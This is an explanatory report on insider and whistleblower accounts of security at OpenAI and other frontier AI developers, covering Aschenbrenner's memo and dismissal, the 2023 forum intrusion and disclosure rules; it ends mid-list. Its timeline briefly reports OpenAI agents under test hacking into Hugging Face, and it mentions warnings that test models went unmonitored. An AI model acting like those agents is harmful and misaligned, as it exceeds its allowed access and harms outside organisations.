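# Insider accounts and whistleblower claims about security at frontier AI developers

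## What insiders can know about an AI company's security

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Rivals and foreign governments want their technology, but the companies tell the public little about how well they protect it. Much of what outsiders know comes from insider accounts, which are statements about a company's security by people who work or used to work there. Some of these people are whistleblowers, who report suspected danger or wrongdoing to a board, a regulator, a legislature or the press. Others answered questions from reporters or researchers.

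Staff at OpenAI were raising security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and many insider accounts appeared in the autumn of 2026. These accounts differ a lot in what they can establish. An employee may know exactly which files she could open without knowing whether a spy ever opened them. Her credibility depends partly on what there is to steal, who wants it, and what her job lets her see.

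### What there is to steal

The most obvious asset is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone who copies them can run or adapt the model without repeating the research. The weights are a digital file that the company can keep on a small number of guarded servers, which makes them easier to defend.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a new model architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, or a cheaper way to run a finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly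 threefold gain each year. A thief can apply stolen methods to every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model, which becomes outdated. Using the methods this way requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief without them can sell the methods to someone who has them.

Algorithmic secrets are in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, often in several of these at once. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit in a few sentences, and participants in RAND's workshop said that even some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. When an insider complains that everybody could read the research channels, the complaint is about algorithmic secrets, and a company does not address it by saying its weights were safe.

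Companies also have plans to protect, such as what they will release and whom their executives will meet. According to the Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026, a court filing alleges that an OpenAI engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Companies must protect user data too, chiefly people's conversations with chatbots. Independent security researchers said in The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that they had found flaws in 2026 that would have let them read ChatGPT users' chat logs.

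### Who might steal it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers by the resources behind a single operation, using a scale from an earlier RAND report about model weights. At the bottom is one person with limited skill, several days and up to $1,000. Next is a capable professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000. The middle level includes criminal groups of about ten professionals with months and $1 million, and also malicious insiders, who have much less money but already have a login. The fourth level is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with roughly 100 people, a year and $10 million. At the top, 1,000 specialists work for years with up to $1 billion.

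State attackers (intelligence services, military units and groups that work for them) are the hardest to defend against, and only partly because of their money. They can break into a network, bribe or blackmail an employee, get their own candidate hired, or intercept communications with the backing of their own country's law, and they can patiently combine these methods. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year, so an AI company could face one without being any state's top priority. RAND's researchers are cautious about whether a company can keep such attackers out at all. They write that the lower levels of defence can "likely thwart" the matching attackers, but say only that one "could plausibly" claim the highest level would stop most operations by the most capable states. Reaching even that level would take isolated facilities, government-standard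 vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, perhaps with government help. These measures would be hard to adopt for companies that attract scientists partly by offering an open research culture.

The scale and the ratings behind it are based on expert judgement. RAND consulted twenty specialists in connection with a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and nobody measured how often the attacks succeed. The specialists thought that even an amateur, the lowest level on the scale, could feasibly use several routes, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. If they are right, a foreign government could probably get into nearly every company, so an insider who makes that claim adds little information unless she names the route.

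### Why outsiders have so little else to go on

Most of the accounts concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private while insiders were complaining. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, a description that excludes Google and Meta, whose AI work is part of much older listed corporations. OpenAI is still private and is reportedly considering a listing in 2027.

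A stock market listing helps outsiders somewhat, because a company that sells shares in the United States has to tell investors about its risks. According to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing cover risks. But risk factors describe what could hurt the business, so they are a poor guide to which employees had access to which files.

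Audits give the public little information either. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found that the leading developers' security commitments were voluntary, not legally binding, and uneven across companies. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published referred to a mixture of standards, including SOC 2, an examination of a firm's controls by outside accountants. A SOC 2 report normally goes to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so the public learns at most that it exists. The study describes compulsory audits, government penetration tests (authorized attacks to find a company's weak points) and incident reports to a regulator as parts of schemes that the United States might set up for AI developers.

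The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal discussions showed how much a company could keep to itself. An outsider took details about the design of the company's technology from an online staff forum. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public, because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the attacker had no connection to a foreign government, according to *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (Portfolio, 2024), an article on a Hungarian business site. The public learned of the theft fifteen months later, from anonymous sources. Laws on data breaches generally exist to protect people's personal information, so a private company can mostly choose to say nothing when somebody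 steals its research methods.

Apart from the companies' own statements, the little evidence available comes from outside hackers who report the flaws they find, from prosecutors, and from insiders. The hackers and prosecutors can show in detail how one person got in on one occasion, but only insiders can describe what a company's security is normally like.

### Who sees what

Ordinary employees can report with authority on what they were able to open themselves. The five people behind much of the NDTV text said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single shared store. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights. A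 researcher who never tried to open those separate stores cannot say whether the controls on them work.

An employee may also be able to learn more than her formal permissions suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants with broad access to a company's code, might show people material they have no clearance to see. An employee's experience could therefore be a better guide to what staff can actually see than the company's own list of permissions.

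Engineers who build and maintain internal tools know whether anyone reviewed a change for security before it went live, and few people outside their teams would notice if no one had. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed tools such as its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models, and that employees often modified them without a security test.

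A security engineer can see from the logs which account signed in, from which machine, what it downloaded and which alarms went off. She often cannot see who was at the keyboard, since an attacker with a stolen password looks much like the employee who owns it. Logs also cover only some systems, and they would not show a recorder hidden in a meeting room or a scientist explaining a method to a friend over dinner. So if she says she found no sign of theft, that counts for more when the theft in question would have left a sign.

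Very few people at an AI company know whether anyone has broken in, and sometimes nobody there does. When a company discovers an intrusion, its investigators, lawyers and top executives learn the details, and everyone else hears what the executives decide to tell them. A researcher who says that her employer has never lost anything important, or that a foreign intelligence service has certainly broken in already, is usually guessing or repeating what she heard.

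Few insiders know the reasons for security decisions, either. Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If that is correct, few people know firsthand why the company turned down a proposal. Others know only the reason they were given, which may not have been the whole reason.

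Insider knowledge also goes out of date. OpenAI and one of the five people said that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, and OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Stuckey joined in October 2024, so an accurate account from someone who left before then can be wrong about the company today.

Insider complaints are hard to use for comparing companies' security. RAND's main recommendation for protecting algorithmic secrets is compartmentalisation, letting each person see only what their work requires. Employees of a company that follows this advice will know little about the rest of the company, whereas a company that ignores it will have hundreds of well-informed potential witnesses. A shortage of complaints about a developer could mean that its security is good, that its staff see too little to complain about, or that they are afraid to complain.

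### Fact, inference and motive

Insiders tend to mix observed facts, inferences and accounts of motive, and evidence that would confirm one kind of statement will not confirm the others. The NDTV text contains all three within a few paragraphs. The statement that anyone with code access could see the details of many projects reports an observed fact. The claim that foreign governments could therefore get sensitive information with relative ease is an inference. Some staff also concluded from their meetings with the leadership that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security, which is an account of motive.

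Suppose a researcher who works on image models says, "In March I opened the folder with the training recipe for the next language model, though I had nothing to do with that project." This is an observed fact. The folder's access log or its permission settings for March would settle it. Without those, a colleague with the same job could say whether he was able to open the folder too. The company might also indirectly confirm the claim by announcing that it has now locked the folder.

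She goes on, "So a foreign service that got hold of my password could have read it too." This is an inference, and it depends on several things she may never have checked. The password has to be enough without a second device, no alarm can go off when a stranger uses it, and the thief has to find the right folder among thousands. A successful penetration test from an ordinary researcher's account would confirm the inference, as would a real break-in by the same route, but the test would show only that the route was open that day. She is in no position to know whether a foreign service ever used it.

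Finally she says, "I told my director, and he left it open because locking it would have delayed the release." This is a claim about motive. It could be confirmed by evidence of the director's reasons at the time, such as his written reply, the minutes of a meeting, or his own testimony. The open folder doesn't show his motive, because he might have thought the risk was small or expected a different team to deal with it. In a fairly similar real case, two OpenAI employees warned executives by e-mail that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. According to The New York Times, which saw messages from the exchange, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. That is good evidence that the schedule influenced them, but weaker evidence that they had dismissed the danger. OpenAI says that it takes every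 such concern seriously.

An insider can be right about the folder, half right about the foreign service and wrong about the director, so a reader has to sort the claims in an account before deciding how much weight the whole account deserves. That weight also depends on other things, such as whether a second source is independent of the first.

### The episodes in order

- Late 2022: before the launch of ChatGPT, some OpenAI employees warn its leaders about security, as five people later tell Reuters.
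- Early 2023: an outsider gets into OpenAI's internal discussions; executives tell staff and the board in April.
- 2023: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, writes an internal memo about Chinese infiltration and later shares it with some board members.
- March 2024: federal agents arrest a former Google employee on charges of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China.
- 11 March 2024: *Time* reports on the fears of employees at leading AI companies, in an article that Mitch and colleagues cite.
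- Spring 2024: Aschenbrenner leaves OpenAI, which dismissed him because of his warnings, he says; OpenAI denies it, as Portfolio reports.
- July 2024: the public learns of the 2023 intrusion.
- January 2026: a federal jury in San Francisco convicts the former Google employee.
- 2026, some months before the summer: two OpenAI employees e-mail executives about the monitoring of models under test.
- July 2026: researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the monorepo.
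- Summer 2026: OpenAI agents under test hack into Hugging Face, another AI company.
- August 2026: an OpenAI executive moves a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.
- 29 September 2026: The New York Times publishes the story of the two employees' e-mails.
- 2 October 2026: OpenAI has fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information, reports Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*.
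- 13 October 2026: the Justice Department announces the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in an executive conference room.
- Late October 2026: the start-up Cathedral Systems says that it hacked into Anthropic and reached staff discussions on Slack, a workplace chat service.
- November 2026: Reuters publishes the five people's account of years of internal warnings at OpenAI.

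## A named account: Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo and dismissal from OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner complained about OpenAI's security under his own name, and OpenAI has responded to some of what he said. He joined the company's new superalignment team in 2023 to look for ways to control future AI systems smarter than any person. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He gave his side that June in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as an edited transcript titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024).

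Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel is the best source for what he claims, but Patel, who introduces him as a friend, mostly lets him talk and does not press him hard. Journalists who summarised the interview left out some of his qualifications, and one or two of these matter a lot for understanding why he lost his job.

### The memo and the warning

Sometime in 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. Three other people told Reuters that the memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", NDTV reported in November 2026. Presumably he meant that China would soon have whatever OpenAI invented. He was describing what spies could do, and none of the reports mentions proof that they had done it. The reports give the memo's title and subject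 but not its text, so outsiders can't tell whether he listed particular weaknesses or argued in general terms.

Aschenbrenner first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders. By his account alone, most of them called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he calls a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. Reuters' sources also say that some board members received it, as does The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Both reports treat the incident as the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff discussions. The dates fit badly, because executives told the staff about that intrusion in April 2023 and he seems to have joined later. He doesn't name the incident in the interview. Patel's transcript once linked his words to a different event, but a footnote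 now withdraws the link.

Within days, Aschenbrenner says, OpenAI's leaders made clear they were very unhappy with him. He adds that the board had "apparently" hassled management about security, which sounds secondhand. He says HR then gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board, and the HR officer told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. All of this rests on his word alone. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a warning in its later statement to the press.

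Still, the warning is plausible. A memo about Chinese infiltration could strike an HR department as an accusation against Chinese colleagues, and The Star notes that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to bar people from jobs because of their nationality. Aschenbrenner concedes that he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic. Goldman's (2025) *Fortune* profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, quotes a former colleague who found him "a bit abrasive" and a current OpenAI researcher who was alarmed at how readily he annoyed his superiors. This doesn't prove that HR warned him, but it makes a clash with management likely, though his manner could have caused it as easily as the memo's subject.

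Patel suggests that OpenAI might say in its defence that Aschenbrenner went outside the regular chain of command. Managers can reasonably want to hear about a weakness before the board does, but by Aschenbrenner's account, he showed the memo to members of the leadership weeks before any director saw it. The board was also part of OpenAI, and its job, as Patel points out, was to make sure that the company kept to its mission.

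### The lawyer's questions and the dismissal

In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all the employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he soon got his job back. Aschenbrenner did not sign, despite what he describes as pressure to do so. He thought the board should probably resign but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board to replace it.

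The technology news site The Information, which broke the news of Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024, described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. The report came out before Aschenbrenner spoke in public, so his own account isn't the only source for his link to the losing side of that dispute.

Aschenbrenner says that a company lawyer took him aside that spring for a talk that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked what he thought about the pace of AI progress, AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything a human brain can), how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked what he had done during the board crisis and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. Only Aschenbrenner has described these questions.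 OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* (2024), which relies on The Information, confirms that an internal investigation came first.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found the leak it accused him of while going through all his digital records. If so, something else must have started the search, and he doesn't say what. It could have been the politics of the previous November, or a leak by somebody else, since OpenAI fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over a similar allegation. None of the reports connects Izmailov with a security memo, so his dismissal slightly favours the company's explanation. But he had also spent time on the safety team, and The Information could not establish what either man had leaked.

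### Two explanations

Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI gave him four reasons for firing him. The main one, and the only one it told employees about, was the leak. The second was the earlier warning over the memo. Third, the company said he had not been forthcoming, because at first he couldn't remember which outsiders he had shared a document with. Fourth, it objected to how he engaged on policy. He had told outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project, and the company cited a private message on the subject that he had sent to a friendly colleague months before.

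Aschenbrenner describes the second ground, the memo, in more than one way. He first says someone made it "very explicit" that the memo was a major reason for the firing. He then quotes the company as telling him it was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asks whether the deciding factor was sending the memo to the board, Aschenbrenner answers that it was the warning he had received for it. Later he says the company would not have fired him without the memo, then returns to the narrower version about the warning.

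The narrower version describes ordinary workplace discipline, in which an employee with a warning on file gets a heavier penalty for the next offence. On this account, the memo was necessary to the dismissal but not its whole cause. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (2024) makes a stronger claim in its headline than in its text, which calls the memo a contributing factor. Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner presented the memo as the real reason. He didn't go that far in the interview, although The Star also reports that he considered the dismissal politically motivated.

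OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment. More than a week after the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* (2024) that the company had still not responded publicly and that readers had only one side of the story. In July, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

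The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. If his narrower version is correct, OpenAI fired him for leaking but would have given him only a warning if he hadn't sent the memo to the board. The leak explanation would then be true but incomplete, and Bourgeois's denial would be false unless OpenAI separates his concerns from his decision to take them over his managers' heads. In that case, her denial would be literally accurate but rather misleading. If the denial is simply true, either nobody told him what he says he was told, or the person who did misdescribed the decision.

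Someone at OpenAI more likely than not said something close to the words Aschenbrenner quotes. The words are specific, and they treat the leak as the offence and the memo only as an aggravating circumstance. A person inventing a grievance would probably have made the memo the main reason for the dismissal. But a remark by one lawyer or HR officer in a dismissal meeting is weaker evidence of why the company's leaders dismissed him.

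### The document he shared with three outsiders

The alleged leak involved a different document from the security memo. In 2023, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the safety, security and preparedness measures the company would need on the way to AGI. He sent this document to three outside researchers for feedback. Neither side claims that OpenAI punished him for showing the security memo to outsiders.

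He says that people at OpenAI shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time. Before he sent the paper, he checked it for anything sensitive and cut a reference to a future cluster (a large installation of chips for training models). The paper still linked to some internal slides, but outsiders couldn't open them. He used a Google Doc and his OpenAI email address, which people leaking secretly don't usually do.

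When Aschenbrenner pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replies that the date was no secret, because the public announcement of the superalignment team gave a four-year planning horizon and Altman talks about such dates openly.

OpenAI's statement to the press did not describe the document, so the company's view of it has to be inferred. Many companies treat an internal paper as confidential until someone with authority approves its release, even if the contents are harmless. On that view, Aschenbrenner broke the rules as soon as he shared the file. The passage he cut even counts slightly against him, because it shows he knew the paper contained something outsiders should not see and trusted his own judgement about the rest.

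The line was not quite public knowledge either. The superalignment team had set itself four years to solve a research problem, which is different from planning for AGI to arrive in that time. A competitor or an investor might want to know that a company was planning for that. His reply also leaves out the second half of the line, and his paraphrase doesn't make clear whether the words about preparedness timelines described OpenAI's plans or criticised them.

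Even so, if his description of the paper is accurate, this was a small breach. The custom he describes is the strongest point in his favour, because if colleagues sent out similar papers without trouble, OpenAI enforced the rule selectively. He says he told a few dozen former colleagues what the company alleged and all of them thought it was insane. Their reaction is weak evidence, since they had heard the story from him.

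Goldman reports a more serious allegation. Several researchers said that at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips that train models) OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny it through spokespeople. If it happened, Aschenbrenner was careless with sensitive numbers while warning others about secrecy, but Goldman writes that the incident had nothing to do with his dismissal.

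### What would settle the cause

OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could decide between the explanations, and the press reports cite none of it. The most useful items would be these:

- The written warning, if there is one. Its wording would show whether the company objected to what he wrote, to his sending it to the board, or to his tone.
- The record that opened the investigation. If a suspected leak started the inquiry and the lawyer asked several people the same questions, the company's explanation gains a lot. If it started with him, before anyone knew of a leak, his does.
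- Messages between the people who decided to fire him, and any drafts of the letter telling him so. An executive who wrote "he already has a warning for the memo" would confirm the narrower version almost by himself.
- The sharing records for Google Docs on OpenAI accounts in 2023. They would show how many employees sent safety papers to outsiders, and HR files would show what happened to those employees.
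- The paper itself. The three researchers may still have their copies.

Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI promoted him a few months before firing him and that Sutskever praised him warmly at the time. He doesn't say whether the promotion came before or after the warning. If it came after, managers promoted him with the warning on file, so they can't have been very eager to punish him for the memo. If it came before, it shows only that they valued his work until the trouble began. Sutskever was Aschenbrenner's ally, so his praise is weak evidence of what Altman's side thought.

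In the interview, Aschenbrenner objects to the reasons OpenAI gave for firing him. He does not say that the firing was unlawful. He accepts that the company had no duty to keep him, and he thinks an open parting over their disagreements would have been reasonable.

### Whether OpenAI was easy to steal from

Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI retaliated against him and his claim that its security was inadequate could each be true or false independently of the other. OpenAI might have had poor security but fired him for an unrelated breach of confidentiality, or it might have had adequate security but punished him for embarrassing its managers in front of the board.

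Aschenbrenner gives less evidence about security in the interview than his tone suggests. Patel asks how easy it would be to steal the leading developers' unpublished methods, and Aschenbrenner answers that it is all "extremely easy". His support comes mainly from Google. He says Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from zero to four, with four able to resist a state, and had placed itself at zero. He also cites the former Google employee arrested in March 2024, who had got past the company's monitoring by copying code into Apple's Notes app and exporting it as a PDF. He reasons that Google probably has the best security of any AI developer, so a start-up's must be worse.

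That is a reasonable inference, but it is not an observation about OpenAI. He does not mention any folder there that was open to everyone or any alarm that failed to go off. His firsthand account is of how the leaders behaved. He says they kept telling him that security was their number one priority, but did not treat it as one when it required serious money or a trade-off. This supports a claim about the company's priorities, but only indirectly supports one about its security controls.

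The five people who spoke to Reuters in 2026 supply some of the missing detail by describing the monorepo and the internal tools. Their accounts make it more likely that Aschenbrenner was right about security, but they can't be counted as fully independent of his, since nobody outside Reuters knows who the five are or whether any of them had read his memo.

His judgment that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" also depended on a forecast. He says in the interview that the theft of the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would hardly matter, and that the danger lies in later models. He wanted the work to start at once because strong defences take years to build and he expected AGI by about 2027. Someone who thought AGI was decades away could have agreed with him about every weakness at OpenAI and still found "egregiously" too strong.

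### What he has gained since

Aschenbrenner left OpenAI shortly before his first shares were due to vest. He says the company still offered him the shares, which were worth close to a million dollars, if he signed an agreement limiting what he could say as a former employee, and that he refused. His own account is the only source for the offer. If it is accurate, he gave up a large sum to be able to speak freely.

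He also had plans that depended on being able to speak publicly. When the interview came out, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicts AGI within a few years and urges the United States to keep it out of China's hands. He launched a hedge fund of the same name with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Goldman reports that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year. It buys shares in chip makers, power companies and other businesses that stand to profit from AI, and a spokesperson says that nearly all of his own wealth is in it.

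Aschenbrenner's fund started in 2024, so it can't have motivated his 2023 memo unless he was already planning it. Some former colleagues suspect that he laid the groundwork while still at OpenAI, because the essay and the fund appeared only two months after he left. Even if they are right, preparing for a June 2024 launch doesn't explain the memo, and circulating a document that drew an official warning would be an odd way to start a business. A former OpenAI employee also told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed the themes of *Situational Awareness* in a talk to the whole company, so he was arguing for these views in front of his employer before he had a fund to promote.

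The fund matters more for the interview, which served partly to launch it. The story of a founder fired for warning about Chinese spies helps promote the idea that AI secrets will decide which country leads the world. The fund therefore gave him a reason to dwell on the memo and the loyalty questions and to make the leak sound trivial. It gave him much less reason to exaggerate how badly OpenAI protected its secrets, since poor security at a lab doesn't raise the price of shares in chip makers and power companies.

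## The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal discussions

Reporters who wrote about Aschenbrenner's memo connected it with a break-in that OpenAI had kept from the public. The New York Times first reported the break-in in July 2024, citing two people who asked for anonymity because they were discussing sensitive company information. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reprints the article more fully than The Star does, and includes part of OpenAI's reply that makes the break-in hard to fit into Aschenbrenner's account.

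### What the intruder reached

According to the two people, the intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, including the staff forum, but not into the systems where the company houses and builds its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023. They also told the board, but the Times does not report when.

Reuters added in a November 2026 report, carried by NDTV, that the stolen material concerned GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. Reuters doesn't say who told it about GPT-4, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and staff were probably discussing it heavily around then. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture and training methods, so even a few sentences from a staff channel could have given a competitor new information. Nobody has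 said publicly how much technical detail the intruder obtained.

OpenAI's remark about the Slack channels is partly reassuring, since it means the intruder stayed out of the restricted ones. But if Reuters is right about GPT-4, employees had been discussing the design of the company's best model where anyone with a staff login could read it, so an attacker could have used even a recruiter's account. This fits the complaint of Reuters' five sources that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

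The intrusion itself is not in real doubt, since OpenAI told Jackson by e-mail that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". It is less certain how far the intruder got. The Times' two sources may have learned about the limits of the theft at the April meeting, in which case they and OpenAI's spokespeople are repeating the results of one internal investigation. That investigation may well have been right, but no outsider is known to have checked it. The press reports don't explain how the intruder got in, how long the access lasted, or how OpenAI noticed.

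### Whether this was Aschenbrenner's incident

The "major security incident" that Aschenbrenner described to Patel came a few weeks after he first showed colleagues his memo. The Times took it to be the forum hack, but OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said in the fuller text that this was an incident "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

The evidence about when he joined supports her. OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, and Patel says that it had just started when Aschenbrenner joined as one of its first members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, just before his first shares were due to vest. Shares at start-ups usually begin to vest after one year. If his did too, he arrived shortly after April 2023 and narrowly missed the staff meeting. Goldman also describes his time at the company as about a year. If he joined after the hack,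 he can't have written an internal memo a few weeks before it.

Reuters reported that he shared the memo with board members later in 2023, after the hack, but its account doesn't establish whether the hack had happened a week or eight months earlier.

Aschenbrenner may have meant the forum hack and described it loosely. As a new employee, he could easily have missed the news in April, heard about it after writing the memo, and later misremembered the hack as happening when he heard about it. He was speaking from memory about the previous year, and Patel's transcript is edited. Bourgeois also objected to how he had characterised "this incident", as if he had been talking about the forum hack, but she was answering questions from the Times, which had made that connection itself.

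The alternative is that he meant a separate incident, later in 2023, that nobody has described in public. This reading takes his words at face value and fits OpenAI's dates. It also better explains why the incident worried him so much that, by his account, he went to the board. A hack that the company had already fixed and the directors already knew about would be a rather odd reason to do that. In that case, the Times made a natural mistake, which Reuters might have repeated.

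If the link Patel withdrew in his footnote led to a report of the forum hack, the footnote would show that there was a separate incident. But the footnote doesn't identify the linked item, and the interview came out a month before the Times story, so the link may have led to something else. An archived copy of the page might show where it led.

A separate incident seems the more likely explanation, perhaps by two to one. A second major incident could plausibly have stayed hidden this long, since the first took fifteen months to reach the press even though OpenAI had told its whole staff about it. But the only evidence for a second incident is one man's phrase, and "major" was his own judgment. It could have been an employee's leak or a near miss, so it shouldn't go on a list of known break-ins at OpenAI until he or the company says what it was.

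### The belief that the intruder was a private individual

OpenAI's executives saw no threat to national security, and did not call the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The press reports don't give the evidence for this belief, which could have been quite strong. Some intruders contact their victims to ask for money or to show off, and others reuse a nickname that investigators can trace to a real person. Clumsy methods would also make an intelligence service slightly less likely, although a competent service can imitate an amateur. If OpenAI had a name and a series of messages from the intruder, its conclusion was reasonable.

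If OpenAI concluded that the attacker had no government ties only because it had found none, that conclusion was weak. A company normally sees only the addresses and tools that an attacker used against its own systems. The FBI can compare them with those from other break-ins, and it may know which freelance hackers work for a foreign service. Calling the FBI was therefore probably the executives' best way to find out whether they were right.

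Even if the intruder was correctly identified as a private individual, the breach could still have threatened national security. Ilia Kolochenko, who leads Platt Law's cybersecurity practice, told Jackson that state-backed criminal groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing trade secrets partly for their own profit and partly for China's Ministry of State Security. An intruder with no government ties could also sell the material afterwards, and a foreign government would be an obvious buyer for details of GPT-4. The former Google employee who stole AI secrets on behalf of China was also a private individual.

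The executives could have made a stronger argument by pointing to what the intruder took. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that the AI of the time was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Aschenbrenner himself thought losing GPT-4's weights would hardly matter. If they were right, the theft did little damage to national security, whoever was behind it.

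This argument covers only the harm from that one theft. Some employees worried that a foreign adversary such as China could also get in, and they saw the hack as evidence of what OpenAI might lose later, when its models were more powerful. Reporting the hack to the FBI might have shown whether a foreign government was already interested.

### Why OpenAI could keep quiet in 2023

The executives' reason for not telling the public was that the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. This roughly matches the standard in American data breach laws. Every state requires companies to notify people when an intruder gets certain personal information about them, such as a Social Security number or the details needed to access a bank account. The theft of a discussion about how GPT-4 works wouldn't require notice unless an employee had also posted someone's personal details in the same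 channels.

Securities rules didn't require OpenAI to disclose the intrusion either, because it was a private company. Even listed companies had no fixed deadline for reporting a cyberattack in April 2023. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, adopted a rule that July giving them four business days to disclose an incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to investors.

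Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, but the victim generally doesn't have to report it. OpenAI's silence was therefore probably lawful, unless it breached an undisclosed contract with an investor or business partner.

OpenAI responded differently when the stolen data belonged to users. In November 2025 an intruder took the names, e-mail addresses and approximate locations of some people who used OpenAI's API, the service that lets developers build its models into their own software. The data came from Mixpanel, an outside firm that analysed user activity for OpenAI. OpenAI learned on 25 November exactly which data was affected, notified the users and posted the news on its website, according to *OpenAI предупредила об утечке данных некоторых пользователей ChatGPT* (2025), a report on the Russian news portal Rambler. The intruder got no passwords, payment details or chat histories.

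OpenAI publicly announced the loss of some e-mail addresses after keeping quiet about the theft of design details for its best model. There is a decent reason for the difference, since users who know that a criminal has their address can watch out for fake messages from OpenAI, while the public could have done nothing about a leak of GPT-4's design. But that doesn't justify keeping the theft from the FBI, which could have investigated.

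### Whether OpenAI could keep quiet in late 2026

OpenAI could probably still keep the same kind of intrusion to itself. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition, as enacted, covers four kinds of event:

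- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
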